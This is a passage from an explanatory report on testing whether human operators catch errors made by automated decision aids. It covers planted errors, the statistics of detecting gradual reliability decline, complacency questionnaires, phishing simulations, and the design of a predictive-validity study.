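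Random audits are also the best source of errors to plant, because they find real mistakes that an operator accepted. An investigator can reuse a mistake's original wording and change only details such as the part number.

Before the test, the investigator can check whether people can recognize the planted errors from the outputs alone. People who know how the aid normally writes receive a mixture of planted errors and ordinary outputs, without the images, and try to pick out the planted ones. If their d′ is clearly above 0, the planted errors differ recognizably from ordinary outputs, and the investigator should rewrite them.

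### Noticing a gradual decline

An aid may also fail by making errors slightly more often, for instance after a software update. The operator may notice some of the errors without realising that the aid has become worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how large a decline has to be before people report it.

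They reanalysed their own earlier experiment, in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios, which began with a training phase of at least 60 outputs in which the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 outputs, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without announcement. The additional errors were false alarms in half the scenarios and missed scratches in the other half. Participants checked each output and pressed a "Failure" button as soon as they judged that the aid had become less reliable than in training.

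Tan and colleagues recorded whether each participant had pressed the button by output 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. For each of these points and each starting reliability, they fitted a curve for the probability of a report:

probability of a report = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × loss))

Here, loss is the fall in reliability in percentage points, *a* determines how often people report a failure when nothing has changed, and *b* measures how strongly reports increase with loss. The detection threshold, −*a* ÷ *b*, is the loss at which the probability of reporting a failure reaches 50%. After 100 outputs from an aid that started at 90%, *a* is −2.359 and *b* is 0.514, so the threshold is 4.6 points.

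| Outputs seen | Threshold, aid starts at 75% | Threshold, aid starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

As people saw more outputs, they could notice much smaller losses in an aid's accuracy. Up to 60 outputs, there was no reliable difference between the aids in the size of the loss needed for people to notice it. After 80 and 100 outputs, the loss needed was clearly larger for the aid that started at 90%.

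The thresholds at 20 outputs are extrapolations. Tan and colleagues tested no loss above 10 points, and even for a 10-point loss the fitted curves give only about a 14% chance of a report within 20 outputs. People might report a drop from 90% to 74% earlier or later than the curve predicts.

A more serious problem is that the threshold isn't adjusted for false reports, so it mixes sensitivity to the decline with readiness to report it. According to the fitted model, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a failure by output 100 when the aid stayed at 75%, and a 9% chance when it stayed at 90%. Someone who reports failures readily will have a low threshold even if she can barely tell a worse aid from an unchanged one.

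We can separate the two by treating a five-point fall as the signal and a report by output 100 as the response. The figures below come from the fitted curves.

| | Aid starts at 75% | Aid starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Report when nothing has changed | 31% | 9% |
| Report after a fall of 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| Report after a fall of 10 points | 91% | 94% |
| d′ for a fall of 5 points | 0.97 | 1.50 |
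| c for a fall of 5 points | 0.00 | 0.62 |

Participants distinguished a five-point fall from no change better with the more reliable aid than with the less reliable one, but they needed more evidence before reporting a fall. This reluctance explains their higher threshold. These figures support Tan and colleagues' suggestion that an aid's early reliability makes people more conservative about reporting a failure.

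Readiness to report also varied greatly between participants. With an unchanged aid that started at 75%, a participant one standard deviation readier to report than average had a 75% chance of pressing the button by output 100, while one equally far below average had a 6% chance. A test that scored operators only by a threshold would rank the readier participant as the better monitor.

These participants knew that a decline might come, and one came in two thirds of the scenarios. They also checked every output against the screen. Operators at work usually are not told to watch for a decline and may not check every output, so they would probably need a larger decline or more time to notice it.

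### How much evidence any observer needs

Part of the difficulty is statistical, and even close attention would not remove it. Suppose an observer learns for certain whether each output is right and wants to know whether the aid's accuracy is still 90% or has fallen to 85%. A wrong output is 1.5 times as likely at 85% accuracy (15% against 10%), so each one multiplies the odds of a decline by 1.5. Each right output multiplies those odds by 0.85 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.944.

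It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply odds. A wrong output adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the evidence for a decline, and a right one subtracts 0.057. If the aid really has fallen to 85%, the average gain per output is

0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057 = 0.0122

To make a decline 20 times as well supported as no change, the evidence has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0. This takes on average 3.0 ÷ 0.0122, or about 245 outputs. In general, if the aid's error rate rises from p to q,

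average outputs needed = ln 20 ÷ [q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))]

| Fall in reliability | Each wrong output multiplies the odds by | Average outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 70% | 1.2 | 468 |
| 75% to 65% | 1.4 | 121 |
| 90% to 85% | 1.5 | 245 |
| 90% to 80% | 2 | 67 |
| 99.5% to 99% | 2 | 1,541 |

An observer who waits for evidence of 20 to 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it if the aid has not changed. She could decide sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but she would raise more false alarms. Many participants in the scratch experiment must have done this, since more than half reported a five-point fall within 100 outputs. The table also suggests why they were more sensitive to a five-point fall from 90% than from 75%. The fall from 90% increases the number of errors by half, compared with only a fifth for the fall from 75%.

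The calculation makes the fall look easier to detect than it would be, because it assumes that the observer knows the old reliability exactly, knows how large the fall would be, starts counting when it happens, and recognises every error. Suppose instead that she can count only her own overrides and, like our inspector in month 8, overrides 40% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones. When the aid's reliability falls from 90% to 85%, her override rate rises only from 5.8% to 7.7%. The same formula then gives about 1,000 outputs, four times as many as if she knew which were wrong.

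People often decide on much less evidence than this. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) had 20 students watch a virtual reality robot sort objects into two coloured bins. The robot's accuracy was 25%, 50% or 75%, and it either stayed the same or changed after participants said they understood it. Participants then kept watching until they felt confident of the robot's accuracy, and reported whether it had increased, decreased or stayed the same.

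Participants stopped after a median of five to seven observations, depending on the condition. They were right in 36.1% of trials with no change, 47.9% of trials with a change of 25 percentage points, and 66.7% of trials with a change of 50 points. By the formula above, it takes about 21 observations on average to get 20-to-1 evidence of a fall from 75% to 50%, three times as many as participants typically made. Five or six are enough for a fall from 75% to 25%, and participants were right in 70% of those trials.

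Furuya and colleagues compare participants with an observer who simply counts successes. When accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, an observer who reports an increase after at least four successes in six would be right 83% of the time, while participants were right 50% of the time. The comparison makes participants look worse than they were, because the same rule would wrongly report an increase in 34% of cases where accuracy stayed at 50%. Participants may also have expected a change, since one occurred in two thirds of the main trials. Even so, they often said they were confident after seeing too little evidence to justify it.

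### Single errors or a gradual decline

A test should use single errors when one wrong output can do serious harm and the operator can check each output, as with a cracked part or a wrong dose.

A gradual decline is the better test when single errors matter little but many together matter a lot, or when the operator's job is to decide whether to keep using the aid. For example, someone who supervises software that sorts customer complaints may never examine most of its decisions. Her test should include periods when the software's accuracy stays constant, because otherwise researchers cannot tell whether she notices declines or tends to report them even when there are none.

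Such a test needs many outputs, because in Tan and colleagues' design 100 outputs produce at most one report. The same number of outputs with 10 planted errors would give 10 chances to see whether the operator overrides the aid. To detect a fall from 70% to 40% in the share of declines that people report, we would need about 42 scenarios with a decline before the change and 42 after it, or 8,400 outputs, plus the scenarios without a decline. Testing many operators once each and reporting the result for the group would usually be more practical. The declines should also be large enough to detect in the time available. If an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% over 100 outputs, an operator who reports nothing may still be waiting for enough evidence.

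Counting errors would be a better way for an organisation to detect small declines than relying on anyone's impression. If auditors test 200 randomly chosen outputs a month, they should have 20-to-1 evidence of a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% after about five weeks. A computer that tallied the inspector's overrides could provide equally strong evidence in about a month, without an audit. But her overrides might also increase because she had become more willing to reject the aid's advice, and the factory could distinguish between these causes only with an audit.

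## Whether a test predicts behaviour in a real failure

Suppose a clinic plants 12 errors among the drafts that each doctor receives in March. One doctor catches nine and another catches four. The clinic could use these scores to describe how well they checked their drafts in March, to rank them, or to forecast what each will do when the aid really gets a dose wrong in November.

A description needs only an accurate count and planted errors of the kinds the clinic cares about. A ranking also needs enough errors per doctor to make luck an unlikely explanation for the difference in scores. It can still be right if both scores are too high by about the same amount. A forecast needs the score itself to hold for another month, another error and a different working day. The test's predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the same operator's behaviour in a later real failure.

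No published study appears to compare operators' scores on planted errors with the same people's behaviour in later real failures. The case that these scores predict such behaviour therefore rests on argument and on evidence from related fields.

### What a forecast assumes

The argument has three premises:

1. The tendency to catch errors is stable, so a doctor who checks well in March also checks well in November.
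2. The planted errors resemble the real one, both in how hard they are to notice and in what she has to do to check them.
3. Workload, stakes and the error rate she expects are about the same in the test and in the failure.

If all three hold, her catch rate in the test is a fair estimate of her chance of catching the real error.

Some evidence supports the first premise, at least over the length of an experiment. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people solved logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance. Their over-reliance rate was a key predictor of how they used the assistance, and those who over-relied used the various kinds differently from those who did not. But an exploratory analysis in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) suggests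 that people learn different strategies depending on the assistance they saw before. If the clinic changes its aid in the summer, the March scores may describe habits that the doctors no longer have.

Habits can also change while the aid stays the same. This seems to have happened in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who rejected a dangerous command much less often late in a session. If every doctor's catch rate falls by 20 points between March and November, a test in March still ranks the doctors correctly, but forecasts based on it are 20 points too high. If only some doctors stop checking, the ranking can be wrong too.

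One failure can also affect how people respond to the next. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a 1989 experiment by Thackray and Touchstone in which an aid for simulated air traffic control failed once early and once late in a two-hour session. Participants responded more slowly to the early failure than to the late one.

The second premise is easy to get wrong, because catch rates depend heavily on the error. In the EduPanel study, experts caught the largest planted errors nearly twice as often as the smallest, so a test using only the largest would have overestimated how often they caught the smallest. Raees and Papangelis point out that results on reliance are hard to apply across domains, and that experiments may misjudge reliance if the tasks are unrealistic or the participants lack expertise in them.

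A planted error must also call for the same kind of check as the real failure. Prinzel recounts the crash of an airliner just after take-off from Detroit in 1987. The crew had not used the taxi checklist to check that the flaps and slats on the wings were extended, and the system that should have warned them was not working. A simulator test suited to this failure would have disabled the warning and recorded whether the crew went through the checklist unprompted. Showing the crew a wrong number on a gauge would have revealed little about this failure.

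Working conditions also make a large difference. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments by Riley in which students could hand a sorting task to an automated system. About 35% used it in normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high. In the 1993 flight simulations by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had no other tasks detected the automation's failures very efficiently, so a test without other tasks would have made almost everyone look reliable.

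Fatigue is another condition that a test is likely to miss. Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, estimate from earlier experiments that performance is 35% worse just after waking and takes about 30 minutes to recover fully. A doctor who takes the test at 10 a.m. may be much worse at checking a dose just after the hospital wakes her at 3 a.m.

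Most of these differences make test scores too high. An operator in a test is usually rested and has few other duties, and if she knows about the planted errors, she expects the aid to be wrong more often. The stakes of real work may have the opposite effect, since she may check more carefully when a mistake could kill someone. On balance, a low score is probably more informative than a high one. A doctor who misses most of the planted errors on a quiet morning is unlikely to do better on a busy night, but a colleague who scores well that morning may do worse later in the day.

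### Questionnaires about complacency

If some people are generally prone to complacency, an organisation might identify them with a questionnaire instead of planting errors. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with 20 statements about everyday automation, such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Singh and colleagues found a relationship between complacency potential and poor monitoring that Prinzel calls "modest".

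Gawron describes another test of the scale by Prinzel and three colleagues in 2001. Forty students monitored an automated system for failures while doing a tracking task and managing fuel by hand, in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Those who scored above the median on the scale did worse at monitoring than those who scored below it.

This result supports the scale, but perhaps not as a measure of complacency. The high scorers were also worse at tracking, which they did by hand. If they had neglected the automated system because they trusted it, they should have had more attention left for tracking. Their scores also correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, so the two questionnaires shared about half of their variation. The scale may partly measure general absent-mindedness. An employer might still find that useful, but would then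 have no reason to expect teaching high scorers about automation to help.

The scale is also dated. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that some of its statements concern video recorders and manual card catalogues. They add that it focuses on trust, whereas researchers now define complacency by how often people check. They wrote ten new statements that name no particular technology and gave them to 475 people online. Based on the answers, the statements fell into two groups, one about using automation to ease a heavy workload and the other about monitoring automation.

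Merritt and colleagues then described situations with a heavy workload and asked people how often they would check the automation. Answers to the monitoring statements correlated at 0.42 (ignoring the sign) with how often people said they would check, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Answers to the workload statements had no significant relationship with it. The workload statements were the ones that correlated with the 1993 scale, which gives some reason to doubt that the older scale measures willingness to check.

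The correlation of 0.42 is between two self-reports from the same survey. Someone who likes to think of herself as careful will say both that she believes in monitoring and that she would monitor in each situation. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking would provide stronger evidence, but it would still measure only whether people check, not whether they catch errors.

General personality tests are no more promising. In the logic-puzzle study, people's over-reliance rates correlated only marginally with the "Big Five" personality traits, which include conscientiousness.

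People's behaviour while using an aid may be a better guide than what they say about themselves. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) grouped people's actions while solving a quiz, summarising an article and planning a trip into recurring patterns, and linked 18 of these patterns to high or low over-reliance. For example, people who over-relied more tended to pause and hesitate before prompting the model. Such patterns could help an organisation describe reliance without planting errors, but they come from the same tasks as the over-reliance scores. To test whether the patterns predict over-reliance, researchers would have to record them before measuring over-reliance in new tasks.

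### Models that predict from the situation

Another approach predicts failures from the situation instead of the person. Sebok and colleagues built a tool for NASA that simulates an astronaut whose automation fails during a long mission. A planner chooses a scenario, such as moving a crewmate with a robotic arm while monitoring the spacecraft's air supply, and specifies how the astronaut has slept recently and how the automation fails. The tool then estimates how well the astronaut will cope.

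Its model of automation adds three equally weighted penalties. The total is larger if the automation does more of the work, if it is normally more reliable, and if nothing signals the failure. The third penalty applies to a display that keeps showing plausible data after a sensor fails, but not to one that goes blank. The first two reflect reviews of many experiments, which found that more capable and more reliable automation improves performance when it works but worsens it on the rare occasions when it fails.

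These models have passed some tests. In *Validating a Model of Automation Supporting the Robotic Arm Controller*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2013) report that data from human operators confirmed a model's predictions of how people respond when the automation fails. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) checked a model of visual attention against a meta-analysis of experiments in which pilots failed to notice unexpected, safety-critical events.

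To validate the tool, Sebok and colleagues compared its predictions with people's performance in each condition, and they say this gave them an opportunity to improve it. If they adjusted the tool to fit those results, it needs another test on new data.

More importantly, such a model predicts differences between conditions rather than between operators. It might correctly forecast that operators generally respond much later when no alert sounds, without identifying the slowest operator. Its penalties for automation also increase predicted task times, which is different from predicting whether someone will override a wrong dose.

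A model of this kind could still make planted-error scores more useful. If doctors are known to catch fewer errors on night shifts, the clinic could lower its forecasts for those shifts without testing every doctor at night. This assumes that working at night affects all of them about equally.

### Phishing simulations

Phishing simulations are the closest thing to planted errors that employers use on a large scale. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. They recorded who clicked, who then did something dangerous such as entering a password, and who reported the email.

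Their results give a reason for caution about forecasting from a test that includes feedback, because the feedback may change the behaviour being measured. Some employees who fell for a simulated scam received training on the spot, as is common practice. The training did not make them more resilient, and it may have made them more susceptible to later scams.

The proportion of staff who fail a phishing test can depend heavily on which fake email they receive. A 2025 trial by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. An employer who had used only the password email would have concluded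 that almost all of its staff were safe.

Both trials measured clicks on simulated emails, so neither shows whether the people who clicked would also fall for a real attack. That would be hard to find out, because spam filters stop many of the cruder real scams but let the simulations through, so the real ones that reach staff may be more convincing. Criminals also choose their targets. An accountant who can make payments may receive much better fakes than her colleagues, so she could do well in every simulation and still fall for a real attack.

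### The limit set by short tests

Even if all three premises held perfectly, a short test would forecast poorly because of chance. Suppose doctors' true catch rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A doctor's score on a test also varies by luck, and the reliability of the test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between doctors:

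reliability = variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + variance due to luck)

The variance of the true rates is 0.15², or 0.0225. For a doctor with a true catch rate p, the variance due to luck is p(1 − p) ÷ n, where n is the number of planted errors. Averaged over all the doctors, p(1 − p) is 0.60 × 0.40 − 0.0225 = 0.2175. For 12 planted errors, this gives

reliability = 0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.2175 ÷ 12) = 0.55

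The correlation between a score and the true value is the square root of the score's reliability. This is a standard result in test theory, which *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies to people's ratings of images.

| Planted errors per doctor | Reliability | Correlation between score and true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
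| 12 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 42 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

With 12 errors, the test would rank two randomly chosen doctors correctly about 77% of the time, and with 42 errors about 86%, if we ignore ties and treat the scores as normally distributed. All of these figures would be lower if the doctors differed less from one another.

Experiments of ordinary length have the same limit. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), each participant made 30 decisions with an AI that was right either 71% or 64% of the time, so each received about 9 or 11 wrong recommendations. That number may be plenty for comparing groups, but it would give only a rough estimate of how much any one participant over-relies.

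For a forecast, the clinic should move each score towards the average, by a proportion that depends on the reliability:

forecast = average rate + reliability × (score − average rate)

The doctor who caught nine errors in 12 scored 75%, so her forecast is 60% + 0.55 × 15 points, or about 68%. Her colleague scored 33%, and his forecast is about 45%. The 42-point gap between their scores shrinks to 23 points in the forecasts. Her true rate could easily be anywhere from 48% to 88%, and even at 68% she would miss nearly one error in three.

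The forecasts move closer together if the premises are only partly true. Suppose that doctors' true catch rates for planted errors correlate at 0.7 with their rates for real ones, and that March rates correlate at 0.8 with November rates. If these two sources of error are independent and the average and spread stay the same, the correlation between the March score and the true rate for real errors in November falls from 0.74 to 0.42, and the forecasts become 65% and 52%. The 0.7 and 0.8 are invented, and nobody has measured the real values.

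The outcome is subject to luck as well. A single real failure is like a test with one error, and its reliability is 0.09. The highest correlation we could then observe between the test and the outcome is

√(reliability of test × reliability of outcome) = √(0.55 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

A test whose scores correlate at 0.2 with whether operators caught one real failure has done almost as well as any test of that length could, though a researcher might conclude that it was nearly worthless. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which studied AI models rather than people, had to allow for the same limit. It compared a questionnaire with human ratings of the models' behaviour. The ratings had reliabilities of only 0.31 to 0.62, so the highest possible correlation was between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait.

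### A study that would settle the matter

To measure predictive validity, researchers would give each operator a test with planted errors, then audit a random sample of her later work for real errors and compare the two results. The audit has to include outputs she overrode as well as those she accepted. Researchers should count needless overrides in both the test and the audit.

They should also record the type of each error and the time since the test. If scores predict whether operators catch wrong doses but not whether they catch wrong diagnoses, the second premise fails for diagnoses. If scores predict performance over the next month but not over the next year, the tendency is not stable enough for a single test, and the organisation would have to repeat it. Recording the workload at the time of each error would allow the same comparison between busy and quiet shifts.

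The size of the study depends on how many real errors the audit finds for each operator. The table shows how many operators the researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a link between operators' catch rates for planted and real errors, and how many outputs they would have to audit if the aid is wrong 5% of the time. The figures are based on a test with 12 planted errors, the same spread of catch rates as before, and a true correlation of 0.5 between the two catch rates.

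| Real errors found per operator | Expected correlation | Operators needed | Outputs to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | about 600 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 0.22 | about 160 | 16,000 |
| 12 | 0.28 | about 100 | 24,000 |

If the aid were wrong only 0.5% of the time, the audits would have to be ten times as large. Their size may be one reason nobody seems to have done such a study. It would be most practical where the aid errs fairly often and the right answer is easy to check, as with invoices.

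Supervisors must not see the scores until the audit is over. If they retrain the low scorers and the training works, those operators will do as well as the rest, and the test will seem to have predicted nothing. But a hospital that learned a doctor misses most wrong doses could not reasonably wait six months to act. The researchers could avoid this problem by choosing work in which mistakes do little harm, or in which a second person checks every decision after the operator makes it.

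Some operators, chosen at random, should skip the test. If the audit finds that they catch fewer real errors than the operators who took it, the test has made operators more careful, and the forecasts apply only to operators who have taken it.

A correlation would show whether the test ranks operators correctly. To judge the forecasts' accuracy, the researchers should group operators by forecast and compare the share of real errors each group caught. Suppose operators forecast to catch 70% of errors catch 50%, and those forecast to catch 50% catch 30%. The ranking is right, but every forecast is 20 points too high, so an organisation could correct the forecasts by subtracting 20.

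The researchers should also compare the test with simpler ways of forecasting missed errors. One is to assume that every operator will catch the average share of errors. Another is to use a log of how often each operator opens the source data, which takes almost no effort to collect and involves no deception. If the log predicts missed errors as well as the test does, there is little reason to plant errors for this purpose.
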